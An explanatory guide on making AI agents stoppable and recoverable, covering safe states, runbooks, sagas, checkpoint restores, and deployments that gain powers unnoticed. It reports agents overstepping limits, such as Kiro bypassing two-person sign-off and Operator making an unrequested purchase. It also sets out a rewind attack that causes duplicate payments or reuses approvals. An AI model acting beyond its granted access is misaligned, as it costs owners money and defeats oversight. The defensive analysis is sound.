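A safe state is a condition in which a system can wait without the harm growing. A refund agent's safe state is fairly simple, since it makes no new payments and requests wait for clerks. The requests can't wait forever, because some customers will have a legal right to their money by a certain date.

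When the breaker trips, a restart agent should normally finish the restart it has begun and start no others. If the agent stops between shutting a server down and bringing it back up, the breaker has caused an outage. Stopping the agent also doesn't fix the original fault, so the breaker should alert an engineer when it trips.

A deployment agent that stops halfway leaves some servers on the old code and some on the new. That may be harmless for an hour if the two versions work together. If they store orders in different formats, running both could corrupt data, and returning every server to the old version is safer. Releasing code in stages makes it easier to pause or to go back.

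Trading agents are the most dangerous to stop. Suppose one buys £100,000 of shares and is about to make a second trade that would offset any fall in the market. If the breaker trips before the second trade, the owner's shares are unprotected, and a 3% fall costs £3,000. Cancelling every unfilled order could increase the loss, because one might be an order to sell if the price drops. Selling everything at once also costs money, especially when there are few buyers, as with the Lobstar tokens.

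A better safe state blocks orders that would increase the owner's exposure but allows those that would reduce it. A trader, or a simple program with its own credentials, then closes the position gradually. Someone has to plan this in advance for each strategy. Tallam's design blocks an action by default if any necessary control fails, which suits refunds but could trap a trading firm in a losing position.

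### Emergency runbooks

After a stop, people have to do the agent's work. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written emergency procedures for every critical process that depends on an agent. Each should include:

- the conditions that trigger it
- step-by-step instructions for doing the work by hand, and how long it should take
- the credentials staff will need
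- main and backup contacts
- the criteria for returning to automation

AWS warns against storing these procedures in a system that depends on the agent's own infrastructure, because staff couldn't read them during an outage. It suggests that staff talk through the steps every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* adds that companies often test each recovery mechanism separately but never together, so they don't discover failures that spread between components until a real incident.

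AWS's example triggers are an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete loss of the agent's infrastructure for five minutes. Both suit an agent that has obviously broken down, but neither would have detected the retailer's fault. Only 20% of its decisions were wrong, and the software would have counted each payment as a success. Fifteen minutes is also far too long for trading. At Knight Capital's average pace, unwanted positions would have grown by more than $2 billion in that time.

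The manual procedure has to be realistic too. If a clerk takes five minutes over each request, 2,000 requests a day need about 21 clerks working eight-hour shifts. A retailer that has cut its refund team to three can't handle that volume manually, even if its runbook calls for it. It would have to decide in advance which refunds to process first and how long the others can wait.

### How often companies withdraw agents

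The most widely quoted figure on stopping agents comes from Sinch (2026), which sells communications infrastructure. In its survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers at large companies in January and February 2026, 74% said their company had rolled back or shut down a customer communications agent after deployment because of a governance failure. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* lists the leading reasons as exposure of customers' data (31%), false statements or risk to the brand (22%) and decisions that nobody could audit (16%).

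The figure could mean that these agents fail often, or that companies are getting better at noticing failures. Sinch uses the second explanation to account for the higher rate, 81%, among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. The survey did not measure how often the agents failed or how quickly anyone noticed, so it can't show which explanation is right. Companies with mature safeguards may also run more agents, or may have improved their safeguards after a failure. Sinch also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it concludes that satisfaction with communications infrastructure is the best predictor of success.

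## Rollback plans for each class of action

Stopping a faulty agent does not reverse what it has already done. Dealing with those effects takes a rollback plan, a written and tested procedure for undoing, compensating for or containing the effects of one class of action. A refund agent might need one plan for payments and another for changes to order records, because the repairs need different people and tools.

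"Rollback" can also mean returning to an earlier version of the agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends a tested rollback procedure for every type of change to an agent, such as a new prompt, tool or model, with automatic rollback by default if quality falls below a threshold. This is good advice, but restoring an earlier prompt does not reverse refunds the agent has already paid, so the shop still has to deal with them.

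Public documents rarely explain how to recover from an agent's actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 research papers and other public sources on agents. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 of them, monitoring records in 37, and recovery in only two. Companies may have recovery plans they don't publish, and the sample was not random.

### What a plan contains

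A usable plan states:

1. the trigger, meaning the measurement or report that starts the plan
2. the person responsible, with a deputy and the credentials they will need
3. the state to save before the agent acts
4. the steps, in order
5. the time allowed, after which the repair becomes harder or someone more senior takes over
6. the effects that will remain even if every step works
7. the date and result of the last test

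Rollback plans need testing because a plan can look complete and still fail. For example, a practice recovery would have revealed that PocketOS stored its backups on the same volume as its database. AWS recommends testing rollback procedures every quarter, which also seems a reasonable minimum for plans that cover an agent's actions.

The list of remaining effects helps a firm decide how much freedom to give the agent. If a refund plan shows that the shop will probably never recover half the money, the shop has a reason to lower its refund caps.

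### Sagas

The standard method for undoing a series of steps comes from database research. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, and often locks the data involved until the transaction ends. If a transaction lasts for hours, everyone else who needs that data has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into smaller ones, T1 to Tn, which release their data as they finish. Each step except the last has a compensating step, C1 to Cn−1. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

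- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything succeeds
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the saga stops after step *j*

The compensating steps run in reverse order, and they do not necessarily restore the earlier state. In an example from Garcia-Molina and Salem, one step reserves a seat on a flight, and its compensating step subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Writing back the old number could erase bookings or cancellations that other people made in the meantime.

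Suppose a customer orders a £60 lamp, and the shop handles the order as a saga:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1: reserve the lamp | C1: release the lamp |
| 2 | T2: charge the card £60 | C2: refund £60 to the card |
| 3 | T3: book a courier | None, because the saga ends when this succeeds |

The courier refuses the booking because it doesn't deliver to the customer's island. The system should now run C2 and then C1. But the customer has closed the card account since paying, so the refund fails. Retrying produces the same error, so the saga can neither finish nor reverse itself.

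Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that the programmer supply an alternative version of the step that reaches the same end by a different method, or that a person correct the problem and let the saga continue. Here the alternative would be a bank transfer to an account the customer names. The shop's agent should not make that transfer, because sending refunds only to the original card is one of the shop's main protections against fraud. A clerk should confirm the account and pay. Until then, the system should record that the shop owes the customer £60, so that no one assumes the refund went through.

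The lamp stays reserved while the clerk sorts this out, because C1 comes after C2. The two steps don't depend on each other and sagas allow parallel branches, so the shop could have run the reservation and the charge in parallel and released the lamp immediately. It could also have avoided the refund by checking the delivery address before charging the card.

Some sagas can recover by going forwards instead. If the courier's booking system were merely down, the shop could keep retrying T3 and would not need to issue a refund. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that forward recovery requires every step to succeed eventually if the system retries it enough times. The lamp order doesn't meet this condition, because retrying T3 would never get the lamp to the island.

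An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write the whole saga in advance. But the 1987 design lets a program specify each compensating step, with the details it needs, when the original step finishes. A harness could do the same by logging the compensating call for every tool call that changes something. The log should be kept where the agent can't edit it, and the code for the compensating steps also has to survive a crash.

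### Why restoring a checkpoint can pay twice

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of the agent's conversation and working state, so that an operator can rewind the agent after an error. Restoring a checkpoint from before a payment removes the payment from the agent's memory but doesn't return the money.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows how restoring a checkpoint can cause a second payment. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. Bob also controls a service meant to confirm receipt, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new transfer, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. He could repeat the trick, and each payment would look legitimate on its own.

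The reference works like an idempotency key, so it catches a duplicate only if the retry uses the same one. An ordinary program would reuse it, but a language model writes each request afresh and may change it. Small rounding differences in the hardware can alter the text even at the setting meant to make the model's output as predictable as possible.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and simulated outside services. The agent repeated the irreversible action in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that did not. The tests were few, and the checkpoint was just before the action, where a restore does the most harm. The team also surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found reports of related faults in all of them, including repeated charges and resent emails. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool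 call would take effect only once.

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can also bring back an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. This attack worked in both trials where the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server also kept a list of used approvals.

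Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions that is not erased when a checkpoint is restored. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If it differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They had not built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be manipulated. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the idea with a repair for the software that saves checkpoints, and tests how five frameworks behave when they resume.

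A shop can prevent most duplicate refunds more simply by having its harness store the idempotency key outside the checkpoint and check the payment company's ledger after any restore.

### STRATUS

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but doesn't undo its changes to outside systems. STRATUS instead undoes changes to a cloud service when an attempted repair fails. This matters because damage often occurs during repairs. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites research by Al Hasan and Biswas that found 547 confirmed safety failures by coding agents, more than 65% of them during bug fixing or setup.

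Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, divide the work among four agents, which detect faults, diagnose them, attempt repairs and undo failed ones. Only the last two can change the service, and never at the same time. A repair works as follows:

1. The system records the state of the service and measures how serious the fault is.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. The system measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
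4. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

Severity is a weighted sum of the numbers of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. The system blocks any change it can't undo or converts it into one it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The undo agent is a fixed procedure that works back through the list of changes.

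If undo always works perfectly, no completed repair attempt can leave the measured severity above its starting level. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression. Severity may still rise during an attempt. In one of their examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. A system that stopped as soon as severity rose would have abandoned a good repair.

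The team tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems in simulated cloud services, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first undid the failed attempt. The test had only 13 problems, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but the gap between retrying with and without undoing is large. The models date from 2024, and better ones would presumably need fewer attempts.

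In a second, less convincing set of tests, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but on eight problems it took advantage of artificial faults that vanished when a component restarted. Real faults, such as a wrong setting, would often come back after a restart.

The guarantee also covers only what the severity score measures, so a repair that emptied every customer's basket could pass if it cleared the alerts, and it holds only if no other agent is changing the service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a change is difficult to undo perfectly when it affects an application's own data or outside systems. STRATUS is therefore a good model for restarts and configuration changes, but it couldn't take back a payment or an email.

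### When undo destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens if someone else has made changes since the agent's mistake. In their file experiments, an agent edited a file after the software had saved a copy. In some cases a colleague then edited it too. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Merge the versions |
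|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

The results were the same for all four test files. The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, so it can separate the agent's changes from the colleague's unless they overlap.

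A less obvious failure occurred in Git, the version-control system. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases. But when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. A programmer who then committed the files could record the result as an ordinary change, without its link to the second line of work.

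In another Git test, a contributor added a commit after the agent's. The rollback command removed the latest commit, so it took the contributor's work out of the project's history instead of the agent's. The contributor's file remained on disk.

An agent created a table in a SQLite database, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have reported success.

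A conditional reversal, which restored an old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written, worked better. It undid the agent's change while keeping changes others had made to different rows, but did nothing if someone had changed the same row.

These were small tests chosen to expose particular weaknesses, and each change finished before the next began, so they do not show how often recovery fails in practice. However, they show that a rollback plan needs a record of what the agent changed as well as a copy of the earlier state. The plan must also specify who resolves conflicts between the agent's change and later work. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command is not enough reason to let an agent act alone.

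### Plans for the four agents

This table gives illustrative entries for everything except the steps, which follow separately for each agent.

| | Wrong refunds | Failed restart | Mistaken trade | Faulty deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The ledger shows a duplicate or unauthorised amount, or a sample reveals wrong decisions | The server is still unhealthy five minutes after restarting | Holdings differ from the intended position | More than 10% of payments fail on the new version |
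| **Person responsible** | Refunds manager | On-call engineer | Trader on duty | On-call engineer, though software makes the first switch |
| **Saved beforehand** | Order status, customer's request and idempotency key | Customers' sessions, logs and a copy of the server's memory | Holdings, unfilled orders and intended position | Previous version, database backup and a log of records the new code changes |
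| **Time allowed** | Until settlement to cancel; five days to contact customers | Ten minutes before an engineer takes over | One minute to cancel orders; one hour to close the position | Five minutes to return to the previous version |
| **What will remain** | Messages already sent and money customers keep | Interrupted requests | Price differences, fees and the trading record | Failed purchases and incorrect data |
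| **Last test** | November 9: cancelled a £1 refund | November 16: moved traffic to the standby | November 12: closed a simulated position | November 19: switched back during a trial release |

#### Refunds

Suppose the ledger and a sample of decisions show 60 wrong refunds of £40 each, or £2,400 in total. Forty are duplicates, and in the other 20 the agent accepted returns after the deadline. Once the agent has been stopped, the refunds manager first asks the payment company which payments have not settled. If 25 of the duplicates can still be cancelled, doing so saves £1,000. The manager then confirms each cancellation in the ledger, because a payment may settle before the cancellation request arrives.

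The other 15 duplicates have reached customers. The shop has a good legal claim to this money, so it sends a polite request with a simple way to repay it. It should not charge customers' cards without asking, because they have not agreed to a new payment. If ten customers return £40 each, the shop recovers £400 for perhaps £45 of staff time.

The shop has a weaker claim to the money it paid for late returns, and few customers are likely to repay it. Honouring all 20 refunds costs £800, which is probably better than using staff time on a dispute the shop might lose. The total loss is then about £1,000 plus staff time, compared with £2,400 if the shop did nothing.

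The refunds may have had other effects, such as marking orders as returned or adding kettles to the stock count. Someone has to correct these records too, reversing only the agent's changes.

#### Restarts

No command can reverse a restart, so most of the plan is preparation. Before restarting a server, the agent should drain it. The load balancer, which distributes customers' requests among servers, stops sending it new requests and lets existing ones finish. A standby server takes over its share of the traffic. The agent then restarts the drained server, checks that it works, and returns it to service before starting on another.

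If draining takes up to five minutes and a restart takes two, restarting ten checkout servers one at a time takes about 70 minutes. The shop has nine working servers throughout, or ten if it has a standby. Nine is enough unless several others have already failed.

If the restarted server doesn't recover, the load balancer should keep traffic away from it and leave the standby in place. The agent should not keep restarting it, since a wrong setting or faulty disk will still be there after each restart. An engineer can look for the cause in the logs and memory saved before the restart, which might otherwise have erased them. Someone should check the payment company's ledger for payments that were in progress when the server stopped.

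Draining can be the wrong choice if the server is corrupting orders or failing most requests, because waiting five minutes prolongs the harm. The plan should let an engineer skip draining in those cases and should list the requests that may need repair afterwards.

#### Trades

Suppose an agent should have bought 1,000 shares at £10 but bought 10,000. The trader on duty first cancels any unfilled orders and waits for the broker to confirm, since an order can fill before the cancellation arrives. The trader then compares the broker's record with the intended position and finds 9,000 extra shares.

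An offsetting order has to sell the 9,000 shares, bought at £10, at the new price. If the market has fallen to £9.90 and a sale this large pushes the average price down to £9.85, the loss is 9,000 × £0.15, or £1,350, plus fees. Selling gradually over an hour might avoid most of that extra 5p drop, saving up to £450, but a further 1% fall during that hour would cost about £900. The plan should set a maximum time and a maximum loss so the trader doesn't hold on in the hope of a better price.

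The offsetting order also needs protection against duplicates. If the harness crashes and sends it twice, the owner will have sold 9,000 shares more than intended and will need another trade to correct that. The plan also can't rely on the exchange cancelling the original trade. Exchanges sometimes do this after obvious errors, but Quoine breached a contract by reversing its mispriced trades.

#### Deployments

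In a staged release, the new version first serves a small share of customers while the rest stay on the old one. Suppose a shop handles 1,000 purchases an hour, 2% of payments normally fail, and a fault in the new code raises this to 20%. If the new version gets 5% of purchases, about five of its payments fail in the first half hour, when the shop would expect fewer than one, and that is enough to stop the release. Releasing to everyone would have caused about 100 failures in the same time.

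Smaller faults take much longer to find. If the failure rate rises only from 2% to 3%, the shop needs about 1,800 purchases on the new version to be reasonably sure that the difference is not due to chance. At 50 purchases an hour, that takes a day and a half. The shop can shorten this by increasing the new version's share of purchases in steps, but this exposes more customers to the fault.

The previous version of the code should stay installed and ready, so that rolling back only requires redirecting traffic. Software can do this automatically when failures pass a set threshold. The team needs to test the rollback as well as the release, because rolling back can also do harm, as it did when Knight Capital removed its new code.

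Going back is safe only if the old code can still use the database. Suppose the new version stores the postcode separately instead of as part of the delivery address. The team can make the change in stages:

1. Add an empty postcode column and leave the address column alone.
2. Deploy code that writes to both columns but still reads the old one.
3. Copy the postcodes from existing orders into the new column.
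4. Deploy code that reads the new column and continues to write to both.
5. After some weeks, stop writing postcodes to the old column, and later remove them from it.

Until the last stage, the previous version can still find every postcode, including those for orders placed that day. After that, rolling back would leave it with missing or outdated addresses. The plan should mark this point, and the team should take a fresh backup before removing the old data.

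Restoring the old code doesn't correct data that the new code has already damaged. If the new code saved the wrong postcode on 300 orders, an engineer needs the log of those changes and a conditional update that corrects only the orders nobody has edited since. Someone also needs to call the courier about any parcels that have already left.

### Actions with no rollback

Garcia-Molina and Salem observed in 1987 that firing a missile may be impossible to undo. They thought it was possible to compensate for some other actions that are hard to undo, such as by sending a second letter to explain a mistaken one or asking a bank to stop a cheque. But a second letter can't take back what the first disclosed, so safeguards have to come before the action takes effect. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checkpoint for human review is useless if it comes after the payment or message has been sent.

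One method is to delay the effect. If an agent sends 200 emails an hour and the software holds each for 15 minutes, staff can still cancel about 50 at any given time. If someone notices a fault within 15 minutes of the first bad email, staff can cancel all the bad emails before any are sent. For deletions, the software can move data to a holding area for a few weeks before a separate process, with credentials the agent doesn't have, removes it.

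A firm can also reduce the size of the first mistake. The agent could send a newsletter to 100 customers and wait to see whether any complain before sending it to 50,000, or transfer £5 to a new supplier and wait for confirmation before sending the other £4,995. Neither method helps with a single disclosure of someone's private data, so a person who can see the content and the recipient should approve it first.

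These actions need a containment plan instead of a rollback plan. It has the same seven parts but aims to stop the harm from spreading. If an agent emails one customer's address to another, the firm might ask the recipient to delete it, tell the person affected and find out whether it has to notify a regulator. If an agent publishes a password, someone should change it immediately, since removing the page won't help if a stranger has already copied the password. If an agent sends cryptocurrency to a stranger, the firm can do little more than secure what is left in the wallet and ask for the money back. A firm that could not afford that loss should not let the agent make such transfers alone.

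## How a deployment becomes operational unnoticed

Approval gates, caps, monitoring and rollback plans protect a firm only if it knows what its agent can do. An agent that began by answering questions may since have gained the ability to act. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can lose its clear bounds "without any explicit institutional decision".

A deployment becomes operational unnoticed when two things are true:

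- The agent can cause an external consequence that it could not cause before.
- Nobody with the authority to grant that power has decided that the agent should have it.

People may have noticed and even approved every change without deciding whether the agent should have the power that the changes add up to. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, sets out what such a decision involves: evidence that the agent can do the work, permission under the law, contracts and company policy, and someone accountable who accepts the remaining risk. The decision also has to cover the agent's actions both in combination and in total. An engineer who fixes a broken login has not made that decision. An agent that is already operational can gain further powers in the same way.

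A change in the model's behaviour is a different problem. A model update might lead a refund agent to issue more or larger refunds, but it does not give the agent new permissions. If a bot's key has always allowed refunds, however, a more capable model may be the first to use it for that.

Firms also extend an agent's powers deliberately. For example, a shop might compare 300 of its bot's suggested refunds with clerks' decisions, find no mistakes, and make the bot operational by letting it pay refunds of up to £50. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's authority grow when new evidence supports it and shrink when the evidence weakens or stops applying, always within a limit set by the agent's owner.

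### Six routes

The simplest way this happens is through a new or updated tool. MCP tools come in bundles called servers, so a team that connects one to look up orders may also get a tool that refunds them. Of the 19,388 servers that Stein examined, 11,174 included at least one tool that takes actions. Vendors can also add tools to a server later. Agents typically fetch the current list of tools when they connect, so an agent may have a new refund tool the day after the vendor adds it. An opt-in setting like the one in AWS's DevOps Agent avoids this.

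A credential may allow more than its label suggests, as PocketOS's web-domain token did. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that limits an agent to reading while its credential permits writing. An agent may also take on the access of the person it works for. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 reported incidents, including the December 2025 interruption at AWS. It reports that Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which would also mean that the access was broader than intended.

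An agent that needs approval for every refund is already operational, but it cannot pay anyone on its own unless someone switches off the approval step. Sometimes nobody has to switch anything off. For example, new incident response plans in Microsoft's SRE Agent start in Autonomous mode.

A deployment can become operational without any change to the agent if another program starts acting on its output. For example, a support bot might mark orders "refund due" for clerks to check, and the finance team might later write a script that pays every marked order overnight. The bot has the same tools, credentials and instructions as before, but its marks now trigger payments. The bot's owners may never hear about the script. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which the agent of the app-building service Lovable wrote an access check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted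 those it should have blocked. Nothing between the agent and publication caught the mistake, and more than 170 apps went live with it. Lovable's customers intended to publish their apps, but they had probably not decided to publish untested access checks.

Delegation between agents has a similar effect. A support bot with no refund tool can still cause refunds if it can send requests to a finance agent that pays them. Hsu and colleagues therefore want an agent's description to include what any other agent may do on its behalf. Liu and colleagues give a group of connected agents the risk tier of its riskiest member.

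Lastly, people connect agents themselves, often for a limited purpose, to accounts that allow much more. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. Similarly, an employee who links an assistant to the company's email so it can draft replies may also be letting it send them.

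### From order lookups to refunds in seven months

In this invented case, a shop's support bot goes from looking up orders to paying refunds:

| Month | What changed | Why it looked small | What the bot could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The shop launches the bot with a vendor's MCP server and a key that can only read orders | The bot only answers questions | Look up orders |
| February | An engineer lets the bot add notes to orders | Clerks had been copying the notes by hand | Add notes |
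| March | The notes start to include a suggested refund | A clerk still decides and pays | Suggest refunds |
| April | The vendor adds a refund tool to the server | The bot's key does not allow refunds | The same as in March |
| May | The key expires, and an engineer replaces it with one labelled "orders" that also allows refunds | It fixes an outage | Request refunds, which the harness sends to a clerk by default |
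| June | The team leader exempts refunds under £20 from approval | Clerks had approved nearly all of them | Pay small refunds alone |
| July | The team leader raises the exemption to £100 for a sale weekend, and nobody lowers it again | It was meant to last three days | Pay most refunds alone |

By August, the bot pays 50 refunds a day without approval. At an average of £40 each, that is £2,000 a day, or £60,000 over 30 days. The shop's software list still describes it as a bot that looks up orders.

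The bot technically became operational in February, when it began to change the shop's records, but someone took that minor step on purpose. It gained the power to request refunds in May, which required both a tool and a credential. The engineer who replaced the key did not know about the refund tool, and the vendor who added the tool did not know what the shop's keys allowed, so neither could see that the bot could now request payments. The clerks could see it because refund requests began to reach them, but they thought of it as a feature that saved typing.

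If someone had asked in January to let the bot pay out £60,000 a month without approval, the shop would probably have wanted a daily cap, monitoring and a rollback plan first. In August it has none of these, because nobody made that request. The bot went from 1 (read-only access) to 3 (executing transactions), the full range of Liu and colleagues' scale for an agent's authority to act. A reviewer who compared each month with the one before would have seen only small changes, so reviews should compare the agent with the last version that someone accountable approved.

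### How common it is

Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the shift towards action tools that Stein found shows that there are now more opportunities for it. The shift was even steeper among tools from registered companies, where action tools' share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%. Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool in it, so these figures include bundled action tools that the user may not have wanted. They are a reasonable indication of which actions are available to agents, but a poor measure of actual use.

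The number of servers that can make payments rose roughly 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew at about the same rate, increasing about 36-fold over the same period. Stein recorded each server's tools at a single date, so the data can't show how many servers started with lookups and added actions later.

Wang and colleagues placed 44 of their 695 incidents in a category close to this one, in which permission for one purpose gradually extends to others. In 28 of the 44, the agent was working largely on its own. Some of the others involve disclosure of private data rather than actions. As with any collection of incidents, these counts can't be used to work out how often this happens.

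Surveys suggest that firms often lose track of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 82% had discovered agents in the previous year that they had not known about, although 68% were highly confident that they could see what agents they had. These unknown agents appeared most often in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on language model platforms (47%). Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

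The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports an earlier survey of 445 professionals, which had a similar sponsor, the agent security company Zenity. In the survey, 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Only 15% said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

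Both sponsors benefit from alarming results. The figures also don't separate agents that can act from those that only read data. A large company that found one forgotten script counts the same as one that found a hundred payment agents. The surveys are better evidence that firms' lists of agents are incomplete than that unapproved agents are moving money.

The most direct evidence of agents in accounts that can move money comes from banks. *Scoop*, an Axios report of October 22 (Mills, 2026), described third-party agents inside customers' accounts at major US banks. Usually the customer had given the agent their login, against the bank's rules. Some agents also appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. In one case, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, an agent called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder.

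An agent can have much more access than its purpose requires. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) describes Meta's assistant Muse, which connects to accounts through the data-sharing service Plaid to help people analyse their spending. Customers often supply their bank login to make the connection. The analysis needs only read access, but a bank login generally allows anything the customer can do online, including sending money.

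Mills relied on unnamed sources and gave no numbers, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that most of the activity came from customers who chose to share their logins. That is probably right, but customers can share a login for one purpose without deciding that an agent should be able to do everything the login allows.

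### Inventories built from credentials

A firm's inventory of its agents is better if it starts from the systems where harm could happen, such as the payment system, the servers and the customer database. For each system, the firm lists every key, token and account that can change something, finds out what uses it, and compares its permissions with the agent's description. If the firm only asks teams to describe their agents, it learns what the teams believe. In August, the shop's support team would still have described a bot that looks up orders. In the payment system, the shop would find a key labelled "orders" that had been used to make about 1,500 refunds in 30 days.

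Hsu and colleagues build this comparison into the lowest level of their Agent Reliability Profile, a document that sets out what an agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those bounds. At this level, software compiles the profile from the firm's documents and settings without running the agent, and records any conflict between the two. The researchers intend these profiles to be cheap enough to cover every agent a firm has. At the next level, the firm tests the running agent to see whether the conflict matters. For the bot, the firm could check whether the key can refund £1 on a test order.

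Credentials would not show, for example, that a finance script pays orders the bot has marked. An assistant that uses an employee's own login looks like the employee, and Mills reports that banks have much the same difficulty with customers. Several programs may also share one key. Revoking keys that nobody needs any more is an easy improvement, and the inventory will probably include some, since only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

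### Changes that should force a review

An inventory is out of date as soon as something changes, so a firm also needs a list of changes that trigger a new review. Hsu and colleagues go further and treat the earlier assurance as void after a material change. Their list includes:

- use in a new domain
- a new class of action with more serious consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- new access
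- new ways for agents to delegate to each other
- a change to the model or harness that could alter behaviour the firm has tested

Other changes need only partial retesting, or none. Voiding the claim puts the burden on whoever wants to keep using the agent, because they have no evidence to rely on without a fresh review. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a vendor ships a new model for a bank's payments agent. The bank suspends the agent's profile until it retests the agent, and its governance committee can see the suspension in the inventory the same day.

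An agent can keep acting after its approval lapses. If the shop's January approval had lapsed in May, the new key would still have worked. The rule stops the agent only if software checks for a valid approval before the agent acts, or someone removes the permissions when the approval lapses.

Triggers also work only when somebody detects the change. The shop's harness could compare the server's tools with an approved list and block any new tool until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the refund tool in April. A script in another department is harder to detect. So are changes to the memory and learned skills of an agent that learns from experience, which *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also counts as triggers.

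An expiry date helps with changes that nobody detects. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a firm could automatically revoke every profile after a set number of days unless someone renews it, and their two worked examples are valid for a month at most. If the shop had tested the bot's key on the first of each month, it would have discovered the refund permission on June 1, before the bot paid any refunds without approval.

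### A short test for one agent

A team can check its own agent by answering five questions:

1. What can the agent's credentials change outside its own workspace, according to the settings of the systems they open?
2. Which programs or other agents act on its output before a person has read it?
3. Which of these effects can happen without anyone's approval?
4. For each effect, who decided that the agent should be able to cause it, and where is the record?
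5. What has changed since that decision in the model, harness, tools, credentials, approval settings or connected systems?

If nobody has recorded a decision to allow an effect, the team should remove the permission until someone with authority makes that decision. If there has been a material change since the decision, the agent needs a new review. The shop's bot fails the fourth question because the only record is January's approval to look up orders. The test establishes only whether someone chose to rely on the agent, so an agent that passes may still be unreliable.

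### The cost of reassessment

Agents change constantly, and a firm that reviewed every change in full would get little use from them. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, and that teams at Stripe continuously create and modify agents on a platform with more than a thousand skills and tools. Too many reviews can also cause approval fatigue, and a committee that has to reapprove 40 agents a week may stop reading its papers carefully. Shi and DiFranzo argue for concentrating people's attention on changes that are consequential or hard to reverse.

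This is a good reason not to review every change, but increases in an agent's power are much rarer and can reasonably be reviewed. Suppose the shop changed its bot 60 times between February and July, mostly to improve the wording of its replies, and a full review takes four hours. Reviewing every change would take 240 hours, while reviewing only the six in the table would take 24, which is modest for a bot that ends up paying out £60,000 a month. Software can do most of the work of identifying which updates need review by comparing what the agent could change before and after each one.

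A firm with thousands of agents can also review the platform they run on. Hsu and colleagues propose a single claim for the whole platform, such as that no agent on it can move money. The platform must enforce this claim in software, and each agent's profile can then refer to it. Staff could change their agents as often as they like within that limit. But if the claim turns out to be false, every profile that depends on it becomes void.

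The agent can also keep working during a review. In May, the shop could have blocked refunds while a manager considered them, and the bot would have kept looking up orders and adding notes.

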